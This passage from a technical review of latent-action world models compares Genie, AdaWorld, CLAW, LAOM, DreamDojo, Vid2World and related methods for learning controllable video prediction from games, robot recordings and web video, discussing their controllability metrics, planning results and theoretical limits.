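The dynamics model has 10.1 billion of Genie's 10.7 billion parameters, a total Bruce and colleagues round to 11 billion. After training, they discard all of the latent-action model except its table of eight codes. A player supplies a starting picture, such as a photograph or sketch, and picks a code from 0 to 7 for each frame. The codes have no labels, so the player has to try them to learn what they do. In examples from the platform games, four of the codes consistently meant left, right, jump and do nothing across different starting pictures.

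To measure controllability, Bruce and colleagues compare two predictions of the same real frame xₜ:

Δₜ PSNR = PSNR(xₜ, x̂ₜ) − PSNR(xₜ, x̂ₜ′)

The model generates x̂ₜ with codes inferred from the real video and x̂ₜ′ with random codes. The controllability score is how much more accurate x̂ₜ is, in decibels, and is about zero if the model ignores the codes. A version with 2.5 billion parameters scored 1.91 decibels four frames ahead, which means that random codes gave roughly 1.5 times the squared error. Another version, whose latent-action model received the tokenizer's output instead of the original pixels, produced slightly more realistic video (an FVD of 38.8 against 40.1). It scored only 1.33 decibels for controllability, probably because the tokenizer had discarded some of the motion.

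A code that just contained the next frame would also score very well on this measure, because the right code would reproduce the real frame and a random one would produce something else. Genie's three-bit code can hold very little of the frame, but the same score is weaker evidence for a model whose code can hold more information.

The imitation test relates the codes to real controls more directly. Bruce and colleagues used the latent-action model, trained only on web video, to label an expert's play in CoinRun, a game that almost certainly did not appear in that video. They trained a policy on these codes, then translated the codes into real actions with a table built from labelled examples. With only 200 labelled examples, the policy solved as many levels as one trained on the expert's real actions. This is strong evidence that the codes transfer to a new game, because the table translates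 them without using the scene. However, the test did not use the dynamics model, so it does not show that an agent could plan or train inside Genie.

Genie was also slow, generating about one frame per second, and its memory covered only 16 frames, or 1.6 seconds of play. Google DeepMind did not release the model or its data. *Learning Generative Interactive Environments By Trained Agent Exploration* (2024) describes a reimplementation called GenieRedux, along with a variant that uses the agent's real actions. The variant avoids errors from the latent-action model, and the real actions are already available when an agent generates the footage.

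### Genie 2, Genie 3 and Genie 4

Later versions accept ordinary controls. Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues (2024) present *Genie 2*, a model that turns a single picture into a three-dimensional world, which a person or agent explores with a keyboard and mouse. A world can last up to a minute, although most of their examples last 10 to 20 seconds. They describe it as a diffusion model that generates video frame by frame, and they use classifier-free guidance to strengthen the influence of the action.

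Parker-Holder and colleagues describe the training data only as a large video dataset and do not explain how the model learned what the keys do. A network cannot learn from video alone that the W key means "forward", so something must have linked the footage to the controls. The link could have come from logged play, from an inverse model's pseudo-labels, or from latent actions that somebody later matched to keys.

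Genie 3 followed in August 2025. It runs in real time at 24 frames per second and stays consistent for minutes, according to NeurIPS's *Keynote #9 Genie 3*. Users move around with keyboard inputs (TechTalks, *The promise and limitations of DeepMind's Genie 3*, 2025). The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 generates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent* lists restricted agent actions among the model's limitations.

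Genie 3 can also change the generated world in response to text, a feature the keynote calls "promptable world events". These prompts allow many more changes than the keyboard does, but like other text prompts they specify an outcome rather than an action that might cause it.

In January 2026, Google opened Genie 3 to subscribers in the United States through a web application. According to *Project Genie* (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026), the application limits each world to 60 seconds and leaves out the text events, and characters are sometimes less controllable. *Project Genie* does not describe the training data or the source of the controls either. It is therefore unclear whether the later Genie models still use latent actions, so their quality is not evidence for the method.

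The latest version, Genie 4, was announced in October 2026 with sound, more advanced physics and steering by Google's Gemini models (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026, *Genie 4*). It became available to eligible subscribers on 18 November (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*).

### AdaWorld: transferring and adapting actions

AdaWorld uses continuous codes to make a world model that adapts quickly to new controls. It first trains the inverse model with the KL penalty described above. It then replaces that model's simple decoder, which produces poor video after a few steps, with a separately trained diffusion model that predicts each frame from up to six earlier frames and the latent action.

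The training set has about 2 billion frames. Roughly half of the training mix comes from 1,016 game environments in which a program pressed buttons at random, favouring one button for a while and then another so that the character travelled further. Random play of this kind is close to the ideal case in the statistical theory. The rest of the mix is mostly video of robots and people, and rendered 3D scenes.

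In one test, the developers took the latent actions from one video and applied them to the first frame of another. Volunteers judged whether the action had carried over in 50 pairs of videos from LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks, and 50 pairs from a collection of household videos. They rated 70.5 per cent of the LIBERO transfers and 61.5 per cent of the household ones successful. A version with eight discrete codes, evidently too few to describe how an arm moves, scored only 3.5 and 21.5 per cent.

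In another test, each model had to learn the controls of an environment that was not in its training data. The developers fine-tuned it for 800 steps on 100 labelled examples of each action, or on 100 labelled drives for nuScenes, a driving dataset. The table gives the PSNR of its predictions in decibels. During pretraining, the version without actions received zeros in their place, and another version received optical flow.

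| Environment | No actions | Optical flow | Eight codes | AdaWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habitat (indoor navigation) | 20.34 | 22.49 | 23.31 | 23.58 |
| Minecraft | 19.44 | 20.71 | 21.33 | 21.59 |
| DMLab (3D mazes) | 20.96 | 22.22 | 22.36 | 22.92 |
| nuScenes (driving) | 20.86 | 20.94 | 21.28 | 21.60 |

Most of the improvement comes from having latent actions of some kind. In Habitat, eight codes added 2.97 decibels, and the continuous code added only another 0.27. The continuous code matters much more in the transfer test, perhaps because that test allows no fine-tuning, which can make up for a coarse code. Three of the four environments here also have only a few separate actions, so a finer code has little more to capture.

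The action-free version is at a slight disadvantage in this comparison because it began fine-tuning with random action inputs, while the others began with averaged codes. When AdaWorld also began with random inputs, it started slightly behind the action-free version but overtook it within 200 steps, so its advantage doesn't depend on the better start.

AdaWorld was also used for planning in four Procgen games. The planner received a picture of the goal, tried sequences of 15 actions in the world model, and had 20 steps to reach the goal in the real game. Across 120 starting scenes, choosing actions at random and planning with the version pretrained without actions both succeeded 26 per cent of the time. AdaWorld succeeded 45 per cent of the time with only its averaged codes, and 57 per cent after fine-tuning. Planning with the game itself as the simulator succeeded 81 per cent of the time,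 so the fine-tuned model closed a little over half of the gap between random choice and planning with perfect prediction.

The result is good evidence that latent actions make a better starting point than plain video prediction, since both versions were trained on the same footage. It does not show that the model can plan in an unfamiliar game, because these games were part of AdaWorld's training data, though the tested levels were not. The effect of fine-tuning also varied by game, raising success in Maze from 41 to 68 per cent but lowering it in Jumper from 68 to 59 per cent.

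A model with continuous codes can still have a simple controller. AdaWorld grouped its codes into 4 to 12 clusters and used each cluster's centre as a button. With eight buttons, the controllability score was 6.26 decibels, close to the 6.47 of the version trained with eight discrete codes.

### CLAW: keeping pictures out of a continuous code

In *CLAW*, Ayalew, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) try to keep a continuous code clean without a KL penalty or a codebook. Their inverse model outputs the code as a vector of 32 numbers, scaled to length 1. A diffusion model then predicts the next frame twice, once from the current frame and the code, and once from the code alone. Training improves the first prediction in the usual way.

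A code that means only "move left" helps little with the second prediction, because it doesn't specify what is moving or where. If that prediction is accurate, the code must contain part of the picture. Training therefore reverses the error signal that reaches the inverse model from the second prediction, so the inverse model learns to make that prediction worse. The strength of this penalty starts at zero and reaches 0.46 after a tenth of the training and 0.99 by halfway. The gradual start lets the forward model learn to rely on the code before the penalty becomes strong.

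Ayalew and colleagues also measure how well a code transfers. They collect scenes in which the player took the same action, infer the code in one scene, and apply it in another. If M₀ is the squared error in the original scene and M₁ the error in the new one, then

leakage = (M₁ − M₀) / (M₁ + M₀)

A code scores 0 if it works equally well in both scenes, 0.5 if the error triples in the new scene, and almost 1 if it only stores the original next frame.

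The table shows leakage, controllability (ΔPSNR in decibels) and planning success in Crafter, a survival game seen from above, and in Procgen's Ninja. Ayalew and colleagues trained all four models themselves.

| Model | Crafter: ΔPSNR / leakage | Crafter: planning | Ninja: ΔPSNR / leakage | Ninja: planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAPO | 9.14 / 0.42 | 47% | 5.27 / 0.35 | 48% |
| AdaWorld | 0.15 / 0.01 | 53% | 2.56 / 0.23 | 47% |
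| CLAW without the penalty | 2.47 / 0.05 | 27% | 4.34 / 0.24 | 25% |
| CLAW | 8.31 / 0.28 | 68% | 9.02 / 0.17 | 57% |

Low leakage is not enough to make a code useful, because a code with no effect on the predictions also transfers perfectly. AdaWorld's leakage in Crafter was almost zero, but its predictions hardly depended on the code. β may have been too large for the data, since Ayalew and colleagues trained on tens of thousands of frames instead of 2 billion.

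CLAW planned best in three of the four games tested, and AdaWorld did best in the fourth, Climber. The penalty clearly helps, since removing it roughly halved the average success rate. Whether it helps by reducing leakage is less clear, because leakage was higher with the penalty than without it in every game except Ninja. Ayalew and colleagues argue that the version without the penalty leaks little only because it makes little use of its codes. The controllability scores fit this explanation, but it doesn't explain why a penalty on information would make the forward model use the codes more.

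Controllability scores also predict planning performance poorly. In Crafter, AdaWorld's planner beat LAPO's even though AdaWorld's predictions barely responded to the latent-action codes. Some of the planning goals may have been easy to reach by chance, and Ayalew and colleagues report no success rate for random actions.

Planning with continuous codes is also difficult because most lists of 32 numbers correspond to no action in the training video, and a planner may find one for which the world model happens to predict success. CLAW's planner therefore replaces every proposed code with the nearest one that the inverse model has produced from real video. To translate codes into controls, it finds the closest match among labelled recordings, 20 for Crafter and 40 for each Procgen game.

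The nearest match can still be an action that the game would block. In one example, the character stood below a water tile, which it could not enter. Given the code for moving up, CLAW turned the water into sand and moved the character onto it. When a game blocks a command, the picture does not change, so the inverse model codes the attempt as doing nothing. Among Crafter transitions with almost no visible change, about 22 per cent were real commands such as blocked moves. A model trained on these codes has no examples of failed attempts to move up.

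### Why games are the easy case

Games suit latent actions for the reasons given by the statistical theory. They usually have one controlled character and a handful of actions. In many platform games the view follows the character, so a step to the right changes far more of the picture than background movement does. Model developers can also generate unlimited random play, in which every action can occur in every situation. AdaWorld and CLAW both used such play for Procgen. Genie used web video, a more realistic source, but restricted it to one genre and filtered out seven-eighths of it.

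Failure in these conditions would be strong evidence against the method, but success is only modest evidence that it will work on a street or in a kitchen. Games are most useful for examining the codes, because researchers can compare them with the real key presses. They needed those key presses to measure how many labels LAPO required and how many of Crafter's motionless frames resulted from a blocked command.

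Even in games, latent actions can encode changes unrelated to the character. In Crafter, which has a day-night cycle, CLAW's code for doing nothing shifts when the light changes. In Ninja, CLAW encoded lights that appeared in the scene as part of the action, so transferring the action to another scene also added the lights. Ayalew and colleagues found the same error in every method that produced plausible video.

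## Latent actions on real-world video: controlled comparisons

Researchers usually cannot compare latent actions with the true ones on ordinary video, because nobody recorded the actions. Some have therefore used real footage as the background for simulated robots, whose actions they know exactly. Others pretrain on real video and then test on robots with recorded controls.

### Moving backgrounds behind simulated robots

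In *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) used four simulated bodies, including a running cheetah and a walking humanoid, in the Distracting Control Suite. This environment plays natural videos behind the body, shakes the camera and changes the body's colour. For each task they recorded 5,000 expert runs of 1,000 steps each. They made the distractions as strong as they could while still letting a policy trained on all the true actions recover most of the expert's performance. Poor visibility therefore can't explain much of a latent-action method's failure.

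They tested the latents in two ways. First, they trained a linear probe to predict the true action from the latent. Second, they trained a policy on the latents, as in LAPO's tests, and used 2 to 128 labelled runs to translate its output into controls. They scored this policy by its return as a fraction of the return of a policy trained with every label.

LAPO, which had worked well on games, did worse here than a policy that imitated the labelled runs and ignored the rest of the video. Nikulin and colleagues then changed LAPO to compare frames up to ten steps apart, use a latent of 8,192 numbers instead of 128, predict learned features instead of pixels, and train on randomly shifted and rotated images. The resulting method, LAOM, had about an eighth of LAPO's probe error, almost as low as the error on video without distractions such as moving backgrounds.

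Widening the latent reduced the error by a factor of 2.5. This fits the linear theory, in which a strongly changing background fills a narrow latent and only a wide one has room for the action. But a wide latent still contains the background, so the policy has to predict that too. LAOM's policy scored at most twice as high as LAPO's, and only slightly higher than plain imitation of the labelled runs.

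Action labels made a much bigger difference. Nikulin and colleagues used the 128 labelled runs, about 2.5 per cent of the data, while training the latent-action model as well as afterwards. As in Zhang and colleagues' simulation, training rewarded latents that predicted the true action. The policy's score rose more than fourfold, to 0.44. Both versions had the same labels, so the comparison cleanly tests the theoretical prediction that labels help more during training than after it. Labels also made narrow latents usable. Reducing the latent from 8,192 numbers to 64 lowered the supervised model's performance by 16 per cent and the unsupervised model's by 63 per cent.

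The result is less encouraging for human video. In one experiment, the unlabelled video showed three of the bodies and the labels came from the fourth. Labels still improved the latents, but the final policy was no better than one trained only to imitate the labelled runs. The researchers also tuned the latent-action methods using true actions, which would be impossible with fully unlabelled video.

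### Telling the model where the agent is

Marking the robot in the video is a less laborious form of supervision. *Segment to Focus* (Fechner, Adnan and colleagues, 2026) draws a box around the agent in the first frame and uses SAM 2.1, a pretrained segmentation model, to track the agent's outline through the video. The paper's method, MaskLAM, then trains LAPO as usual but counts prediction errors only on the agent's pixels. Encoding the background no longer reduces the error, so training doesn't encourage it.

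The networks still receive full frames because a gripper's movement may depend on the cup in front of it, and blacking out everything except the robot would remove the cup. However, training never requires the forward model to predict the cup correctly, so it could not serve as a world model itself, and the latents would have to control a separate one.

The table shows averages over the same four bodies, with somewhat milder distractions than in the earlier study. The action error is relative to the variance of the expert's actions, and the return is relative to the expert's return. The version with labels used 128,000 labelled steps, about 1.4 per cent of the training data.

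| Method | Plain background: error / return | Moving background: error / return |
|---|---|---|
| LAPO | 0.30 / 0.24 | 0.51 / 0.08 |
| MaskLAM, masks from SAM | 0.21 / 0.49 | 0.23 / 0.36 |
| LAOM with action labels | 0.21 / 0.61 | 0.22 / 0.57 |

With moving backgrounds, masks reduced the action error almost to that of the labelled version, but closed only just over half the gap in return. They also doubled LAPO's return on plain backgrounds, so not all of their benefit comes from removing distractions. On ten simulated robot-arm tasks with moving backgrounds, perfect masks from the simulator raised relative success from 0.64 to 0.84, about the same as LAPO achieved without distractions.

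Masks work better with a fixed camera than with a head-mounted one, because a mask cannot isolate the changes caused by the wearer's movement.

Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Agent States for Latent Action Modeling*, use neither masks nor action labels. They compress each frame into a short vector, and the inverse model computes the latent action from two of these vectors. Training also requires that each vector be matched to its own frame among neighbouring frames of the same video, using image features from anywhere in the picture. A tree in the background and the robot's colour appear in all the neighbouring frames, so neither helps to pick the right one. The robot's pose helps because it keeps changing, but a passer-by's pose would too, so the method presumably depends on the robot being the most distinctive moving thing in the scene.

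Xie and colleagues measured contamination by freezing either the background's motion or the robot's and recording how much the latent changed. The table gives the background's share of the total response and the average return, with 32 labelled runs for translating latents into controls.

| Method | Labelled steps used to train the latents | Background's share | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAPO | 0 | 76% | 0.10 |
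| LAOM | 0 | 40% | 0.18 |
| MaskLAM | 0 | 19% | 0.21 |
| Xie and colleagues' method | 0 | 9% | 0.37 |
| LAOM | 32,000 | 27% | 0.27 |
| LAOM | 128,000 | 25% | 0.41 |

The new method beat LAOM with 32,000 labels, the number of steps in the 32 runs. "Requires supervision" in the 2025 paper's title was therefore too strong, at least for these tasks. But four times as many labels still gave a higher average return, and no method made the humanoid walk well (the best score on that task was 0.06).

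### Web video without a common body

Videos of simulated robots with other videos playing in the background are still unusual, because one body stays in view throughout. *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (Garrido, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on YoutubeTemporal-1B, a very large collection of varied YouTube videos. The model predicts the features of V-JEPA 2, a pretrained video encoder, instead of pixels. It receives four-second clips and represents the change at each step with 128 numbers.

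The researchers compared three ways to limit how much information the latent carries. One adds noise through a KL penalty, as AdaWorld does. Another pushes most of the latent's 128 numbers towards zero. The third uses a codebook with 16 to 32,768 entries. The first two let the researchers adjust the amount of information over a wide range. Even the largest codebook barely improved on a model with no latent. In a video of a man walking into a room, the noisy and sparse latents reproduced him fairly well, while the codebook produced a moving blob.

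A latent that describes more might just be storing the next frame. Garrido and colleagues tested this by joining unrelated clips together, so that a model could predict the first frame after the cut only by copying it through the latent. The prediction error at least doubled for every model, so none of them could copy a frame well. They also transferred latents from one clip to another, inferred them again from the result and applied them to the original clip. With the most permissive noisy latents, the LPIPS error on videos of human activities rose from 0.20 to 0.26. With the most restrictive codebook, it rose only from 0.32 to 0.33, but the predictions were poor to begin with.

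The latents mostly describe movement at a particular place in the picture. When the researchers applied the latent of a man walking left to a clip of two people, only the person closest to his position in the frame began to move. When they applied the latent of a man moving left to a flying ball, the ball stopped and then went left. YouTube videos don't all show the same kind of body, so position relative to the camera is the only frame of reference they have in common.

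This makes the latents flexible but harder to use as controls. If a camera faces a robot, "move the gripper to the robot's left" means moving it to the right in the picture. Garrido and colleagues therefore trained a small network, the controller, to map a real action and the current frame to a latent. Without the frame, the controller converged on latents that produced no movement, so a short dictionary from codes to controls is not enough here.

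They tested planning with an arm and with a mobile robot. The planner received a starting frame and a goal frame from a recording and searched for movements that led from one to the other. The arm error is the difference between the planned and recorded displacement, summed over three directions. The navigation error compares the shape of the planned and recorded paths.

| Model | Arm error (m) | Navigation error |
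|---|---|---|
| Web video, noisy latents | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Web video, sparse latents | 0.13 | 0.42 |
| Web video, codebook | 0.14 | 0.42 |
| V-JEPA 2-AC, trained with robot actions | 0.15 | – |
| Best arm model trained with actions | 0.05 | – |
| NWM, navigation model trained with actions | – | 0.35 |
| NoMaD, navigation policy | – | 0.52 |

The latent-action models did about as well as one labelled baseline, but the best of them had twice the error of the strongest labelled arm model. The arm plans covered only three steps at four frames per second, and they were scored against recordings without being run on a robot. The result is still impressive for a world model trained on no robot video.

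The comparison tests whether web video can replace labelled data in training the world model itself. It does not show that a few labels would be enough, because the controller trained on the labelled robot recordings in DROID for 3,000 steps of 256 clips each.

Adding DROID video of the target robot to pretraining, without its actions, greatly reduced the arm error. The error fell as low as 0.06, close to that of the best labelled model. The reverse mismatch also caused errors. When a model trained only on DROID was given the latent for a person entering a room, it generated a robot arm instead.

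### DreamDojo's four-way comparison

YouTube video differs from robot video in viewpoint as well as in content. DreamDojo, the NVIDIA robot world model of Gao and colleagues, uses first-person video of people handling objects, which is a closer match. Its training has three stages:

1. The world model learns to predict human video from latent actions.
2. Post-training adapts the whole model to the target robot's own controls.
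3. A faster copy of the model learns to reproduce its predictions in 4 denoising steps instead of 35.

A separate network of 700 million parameters produces the latent actions by encoding the change between two frames as 32 numbers, with a KL penalty weighted at only one millionth. The world model starts from Cosmos-Predict2.5, a video generator pretrained on web video, and comes in versions with 2 and 14 billion parameters. The third stage raises the world model's speed from 2.7 to 10.8 frames per second, fast enough for a person to steer a virtual robot live, but lowers PSNR by about 0.9 decibels over a one-minute prediction.

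Gao and colleagues tested whether latent actions help by comparing four kinds of pretraining, each followed by the same labelled training on GR-1, a humanoid robot. They used two sets of human video with known hand movements. For In-lab, people wore tracking gloves, and software converted their movements into GR-1 commands. For EgoDex, an Apple Vision Pro headset recorded the hand poses. In the test videos, GR-1 handles objects that appear in the human videos but not in its own training data. The table gives PSNR in decibels.

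| Pretraining on human video | In-lab | EgoDex |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.58 | 19.95 |
| Video only, no actions | 20.80 | 19.92 |
| Latent actions | 20.91 | 20.34 |
| True actions from gloves or headset | 20.96 | 20.47 |

Latent actions closed about 88 per cent of the gap between no pretraining and true actions on In-lab, and 75 per cent on EgoDex. However, the gaps are small, at 0.38 and 0.52 decibels respectively. Even the larger one corresponds to only an 11 per cent reduction in squared error.

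The source of the benefit also differs between the two tests. On In-lab, video without actions closed 58 per cent of the gap, and latent actions added only 0.12 decibels. Gao and colleagues report a single figure for each version, so a difference that small might not appear if the training were repeated. On EgoDex, video alone didn't help, and latent actions added 0.42 decibels. The EgoDex result is the better evidence that the model needs some description of the action to learn from human video.

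All four versions started from Cosmos-Predict2.5, so "none" means no additional human video. The comparison therefore measures what this video adds to a model that already predicts video well. A model trained from scratch might gain more. The latent-action network had also trained on unlabelled video of several robots, including GR-1, which may have helped its codes transfer from human hands to that robot.

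How the actions enter the network mattered more than pretraining. In a test without any human video, Gao and colleagues compared giving the model the whole sequence of actions at once with giving each part of the video only its own actions. On recordings of unusual actions, such as reaching for an object and missing, the second method raised PSNR from 19.48 to 20.78 decibels. This gain is more than twice the largest gain from pretraining in the table.

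Twelve volunteers also preferred DreamDojo's predictions to those of Cosmos-Predict2.5. They compared pairs of predictions for 50 scenes with backgrounds edited to resemble those in the human videos. They preferred the 2-billion-parameter version of DreamDojo 62.5 per cent of the time for correct physics and 63.5 per cent for following the action. For the 14-billion-parameter version, the figures were 73.5 and 72.6 per cent.

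Cosmos-Predict2.5 had the same kind of robot training but no human video. The volunteers' preference is therefore evidence for the whole recipe, and does not separate the effect of latent actions from that of the additional video. Model size may also have helped, since the volunteers preferred the larger DreamDojo to the smaller one.

### Other ways to define an action

DreamDojo's latent actions encode whatever helps to reconstruct the next frame. Several newer methods define them differently, usually so that each one means the same thing in different scenes.

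The game and camera model *Olaf-World* relies on the visible effects of actions that are not themselves observed. Walking forward changes the pixels of a forest and a corridor differently, but a good video encoder may represent the two changes similarly. *Olaf-World*'s training objective, Seq-Δ-REPA, combines the latent actions over a clip and matches them to the change in a frozen video encoder's features. Using the same encoder for every clip gives the latent actions a common reference, which reconstructing each clip separately does not provide.

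Xie and colleagues added this objective to other latent-action models. When natural videos played behind simulated robots, it slightly worsened the latents on average, because the background filled most of the frame and dominated the change in features. On six sets of real robot recordings, it made the latents much better at predicting the movement of the robot's hand, and the average error fell from 0.53 to 0.35. The error was 0.31 for their own method and 0.51 for DreamDojo's published latents, which had no further training on these datasets.

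Xie and colleagues then translated the latents into robot commands and fed them to a world model that already took such commands as input. On one dataset, predictions had a PSNR of 26.05 decibels with the true commands and 21.46 with commands from an unrelated clip. The commands translated from latents gave 23.35, only 41 per cent of the way from the unrelated commands to the true ones. Wrist rotation and gripper commands were especially hard to recover, probably because they change little in the picture.

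CLAP uses labelled recordings more directly. Xie and colleagues describe it as aligning latents from video with representations of real robot actions. This links the latents to controls from the start, but it requires robot data with actions.

*OnlyAct* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) learns the codes without reconstructing the next frame. It gives two frames to V-JEPA 2 and adjusts the encoder so that its output reflects the motion and not the scene. The method uses optical flow to find the moving region and pastes it onto a background from another video. Training pulls the codes for the original and altered pairs together, and pushes apart codes for different moments of the same video. When the camera moves, pasting would destroy part of the action, so the method changes only the colours.

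OnlyAct compares its codes with those of AdaWorld and DreamDojo's latent-action model, after retraining both on the same 168,000 pairs of frames. Across 12 robot and camera datasets, a linear probe on OnlyAct's codes explained 49 per cent of the variance in the true actions, compared with 21 per cent for DreamDojo's and 7 per cent for AdaWorld's. V-JEPA 2 without any adjustment reached 35 per cent. Much of OnlyAct's advantage therefore comes from an encoder that had already trained on a huge amount of video, while the other two models learned from the 168,000 pairs alone. The comparison shows that a pretrained encoder is a good starting point, but DreamDojo's original latents may be better than those of the retrained model.

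Li and colleagues also trained the same world model with each set of codes and then fine-tuned it on real controls. On driving video, the three versions ended within 0.01 decibels of one another in PSNR, but the rank correlation between commanded and generated forward motion was 0.93 with OnlyAct's codes, 0.72 with DreamDojo's and 0.63 with AdaWorld's. Because PSNR did not reflect this difference, there is reason for caution about the small PSNR gains in DreamDojo's own comparison.

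*Action Forcing* (Sundar, Hou et al., 2026) replaces the learned code with a direct measurement of motion. It uses 88 hours of video from small rovers driving through 11 cities. The rovers' commands were recorded, but network delays made them so unreliable that they destabilised training. The method instead tracks a grid of 100 points for half a second, which gives 200 numbers, and applies principal component analysis to them. The first component corresponds to driving forwards or backwards and explains about 60 per cent of the variance. The second corresponds to turning and explains about 20 per cent.

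These two numbers become the world model's controls. Flipping the sign of the first turns a forward command into a reverse one, although reversing makes up less than 1 per cent of the footage. The finished model failed to follow 3 per cent of commands overall and 7 per cent of commands to drive straight back. Some rival models failed far more often at reversing, up to 93 per cent of the time. Two others followed commands slightly better than the rover model but distorted the scene in 71 and 80 per cent of their videos, compared with 17 per cent for the rover model. The comparison gave the rover model an advantage, because the test scenes came from rover footage and the test measured motion with the same tracking method used in training.

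When Sundar and colleagues trained the model only to predict the video from the two controls, it failed to follow 88 per cent of commands, so they needed an additional network that checked during training whether the generated video moved as requested. The method also covers only movements that are common in the footage and shift much of the picture. If a fixed camera filmed an arm, the largest components would describe whatever moved most, which might not be the arm.

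### Returns to more video

Video is abundant, so a method that scales well might not need perfect codes, but adding video has so far brought fairly small improvements. The fourfold increase in video described earlier lowered the DreamSim error of *OpenNWM* by only about 6 per cent. The full collection has 17.5 million frames from 15 sources, including walkers, ground robots and drones. The model's latent-action network also learns to predict measured motion wherever a source provides it, so the pretraining uses some labels.

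DreamDojo shows a similar pattern. Pretraining on the 55 hours of In-lab video raised PSNR on unusual robot actions by 0.28 decibels. Adding EgoDex and the main collection, almost 45,000 hours in total, raised the gain only to 0.38. All versions trained for the same number of steps, so the larger collections might have helped more with longer training. In the YouTube study, Garrido and colleagues found that more data improved prediction of web video but had no clear effect on planning with the robot arm, although longer training did improve planning.

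One possible reason is that the tests are too simple. Moving an arm a short distance does not require knowledge of how people dance or play the guitar. A larger collection might help more in a test with many unfamiliar objects. Another possible reason is that video of the wrong kind cannot supply the missing information. The large improvement from adding unlabelled DROID video is consistent with this.

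### How the results compare with the theory

The theory predicts that labels should matter most when the background changes a lot. This fits well with Fechner and colleagues' table, where moving backgrounds raised LAPO's error from 0.30 to 0.51 but hardly affected the version trained with labels. In Nikulin and colleagues' experiments without distractions, labels still helped, but every method worked well, including an ordinary inverse model.

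The success of methods without action labels does not contradict Misra and colleagues' theorem about the row of lights. In that example, nothing in the picture distinguishes the agent's light from the rest, whereas a robot looks different from the video behind it. Drawing a box around the robot in the first frame also identifies the agent, which is the information missing from the lights example. Xie and colleagues' method has no such box, so it must rely on the robot's changing pose to distinguish it from the background.

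The theory also predicts a sharp threshold once the background varies more than the action. In the closest test, Xie and colleagues sped up the background videos by up to 16 times. On the hopping task, LAOM's action error rose from 2.70 to 3.40, and their own method's rose from 1.14 to 1.50. Both errors rose gradually, but LAOM's latents already contained a lot of background information at normal speed, so the experiment may have started beyond the threshold. A better test would start with a still background and increase its motion in small steps.

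## Adding action inputs to pretrained video models

A video generator trained on web footage has already learned p(o′ | h), the distribution of what happens next. Engineers can therefore skip inferring actions from that footage. They add an action input to the pretrained generator and train it further on action-labelled recordings. This training only has to teach the generator which action leads to which of the futures it can already produce.

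*Vid2World* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) converts a generator in this way for robots, a shooting game and outdoor navigation. *Walk through Paintings* (Bagchi, Bao and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method, EgoWM, for wheeled and humanoid robots.

### From whole clips to single frames

A conventional video generator uses later frames as well as earlier ones to produce each frame. An interactive model can't do this because nobody has chosen the later actions yet. Huang and colleagues start from DynamiCrafter, a 1.1-billion-parameter generator that animates still images, and change the two kinds of layer that use later frames.

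Attention layers weigh how relevant each frame is to every other, so a mask that hides the later frames is enough. Convolution layers are harder to change because each has a fixed weight for the next frame:

output at t = w₋₁ z(t−1) + w₀ z(t) + w₁ z(t+1)

Here z(t) is the network's internal description of frame t. Deleting the last term would discard part of what the layer has learned. Huang and colleagues instead estimate the missing frame by continuing the latest change in a straight line, so that z(t+1) ≈ 2z(t) − z(t−1). Substituting this leaves only the present and the past:

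output at t ≈ (w₋₁ − w₁) z(t−1) + (w₀ + 2w₁) z(t)

After 30,000 training steps on robot video, this version reached a PSNR of 23.4 decibels, compared with 22.9 for simply deleting the term.

The training noise also has to change. Conventional training applies the same noise level to every frame of a clip, but an interactive model works from clean past frames and one noisy new frame. Huang and colleagues therefore give each frame its own random noise level, so that the network also learns to denoise a new frame when the past frames are clean.

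EgoWM keeps the base model's way of handling time, generating 8 or 16 frames at once depending on the model. This suits a planner, which proposes whole sequences of actions, but a player would have to choose several actions before seeing the result of the first.

### Where the action enters

A diffusion network has to treat a very noisy clip differently from an almost clean one. Its layers therefore receive the current noise level, called the diffusion timestep, as a list of numbers (an embedding), and use it to scale and shift their internal features. Both methods send the action through this existing route. In EgoWM, each such layer computes

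scale, shift, gate = F(e_noise + e_action)

where F is part of the pretrained network, the gate controls how much the layer contributes, and a small new network computes e_action from the robot's controls. Each frame has its own action embedding. Every video diffusion model has some form of this route, so Bagchi and colleagues could use the method on three generators: Stable Video Diffusion (SVD), a 2-billion-parameter version of Cosmos, and Wan, which has 14 billion parameters. Cosmos and Wan compress four frames into one internal frame, so EgoWM merges the action embeddings at the same ratio.

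To measure how well a model follows actions, Bagchi and colleagues track objects such as houses and tables through the real and generated videos. Their structural consistency score is the average overlap between an object's outlines in the two videos, on a scale from 0 to 100. If the camera turns too far in the generated video, the outlines overlap less and the score falls, even if the picture is sharp.

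Cosmos scored 27.0 at 16 frames ahead when controlling a humanoid's 25 degrees of freedom. The score fell to 14.9 when the network received one embedding for the whole action sequence, and to 23.7 when it received actions in chunks, as in DreamDojo. In another test, SVD, trained on a campus and tested in suburbs, scored 29.7 when actions entered through the timestep route and 22.7 when they entered through separate attention layers. The choice of route therefore affects both how precise control is and how well it carries over to new places.

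### Strengthening the action with guidance

Even with an action input, a network may rely mostly on the past frames, which often predict the next one well. Huang and colleagues counter this with classifier-free guidance. During training they hide each action with probability 0.2, so that the same network learns to predict both with and without the latest action. To generate a frame, they compute both estimates of the noise and exaggerate the difference:

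ε_guided = (1 + λ) ε_with action − λ ε_without action

They show that this corresponds, with exact estimates, to sampling from

p̃(o′ | h, a) ∝ p(o′ | h) · p(a | h, o′)^(1+λ)

With λ = 0, this is the product of a video predictor and an inverse model. Raising λ gives the inverse model more weight. Guidance improved PSNR from 23.4 to 23.9 decibels in the 30,000-step robot comparison. In the shooting game, increasing λ improved the predictions at first, then made them worse as the pictures became over-sharpened.

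Huang and colleagues also argue that guidance in effect performs the intervention do(a). Causal theory doesn't support this, because both estimates come from observational data. In the icy-road example, guidance amplifies the confounding. Early braking stops the car 64 per cent of the time in the recordings but would do so 80 per cent of the time if imposed. Applying the formula with λ = 2.5, the value used in Vid2World, lowers the prediction to 37 per cent. For late braking, it raises the prediction from the recorded 83 per cent to 95, although the correct figure is 55.

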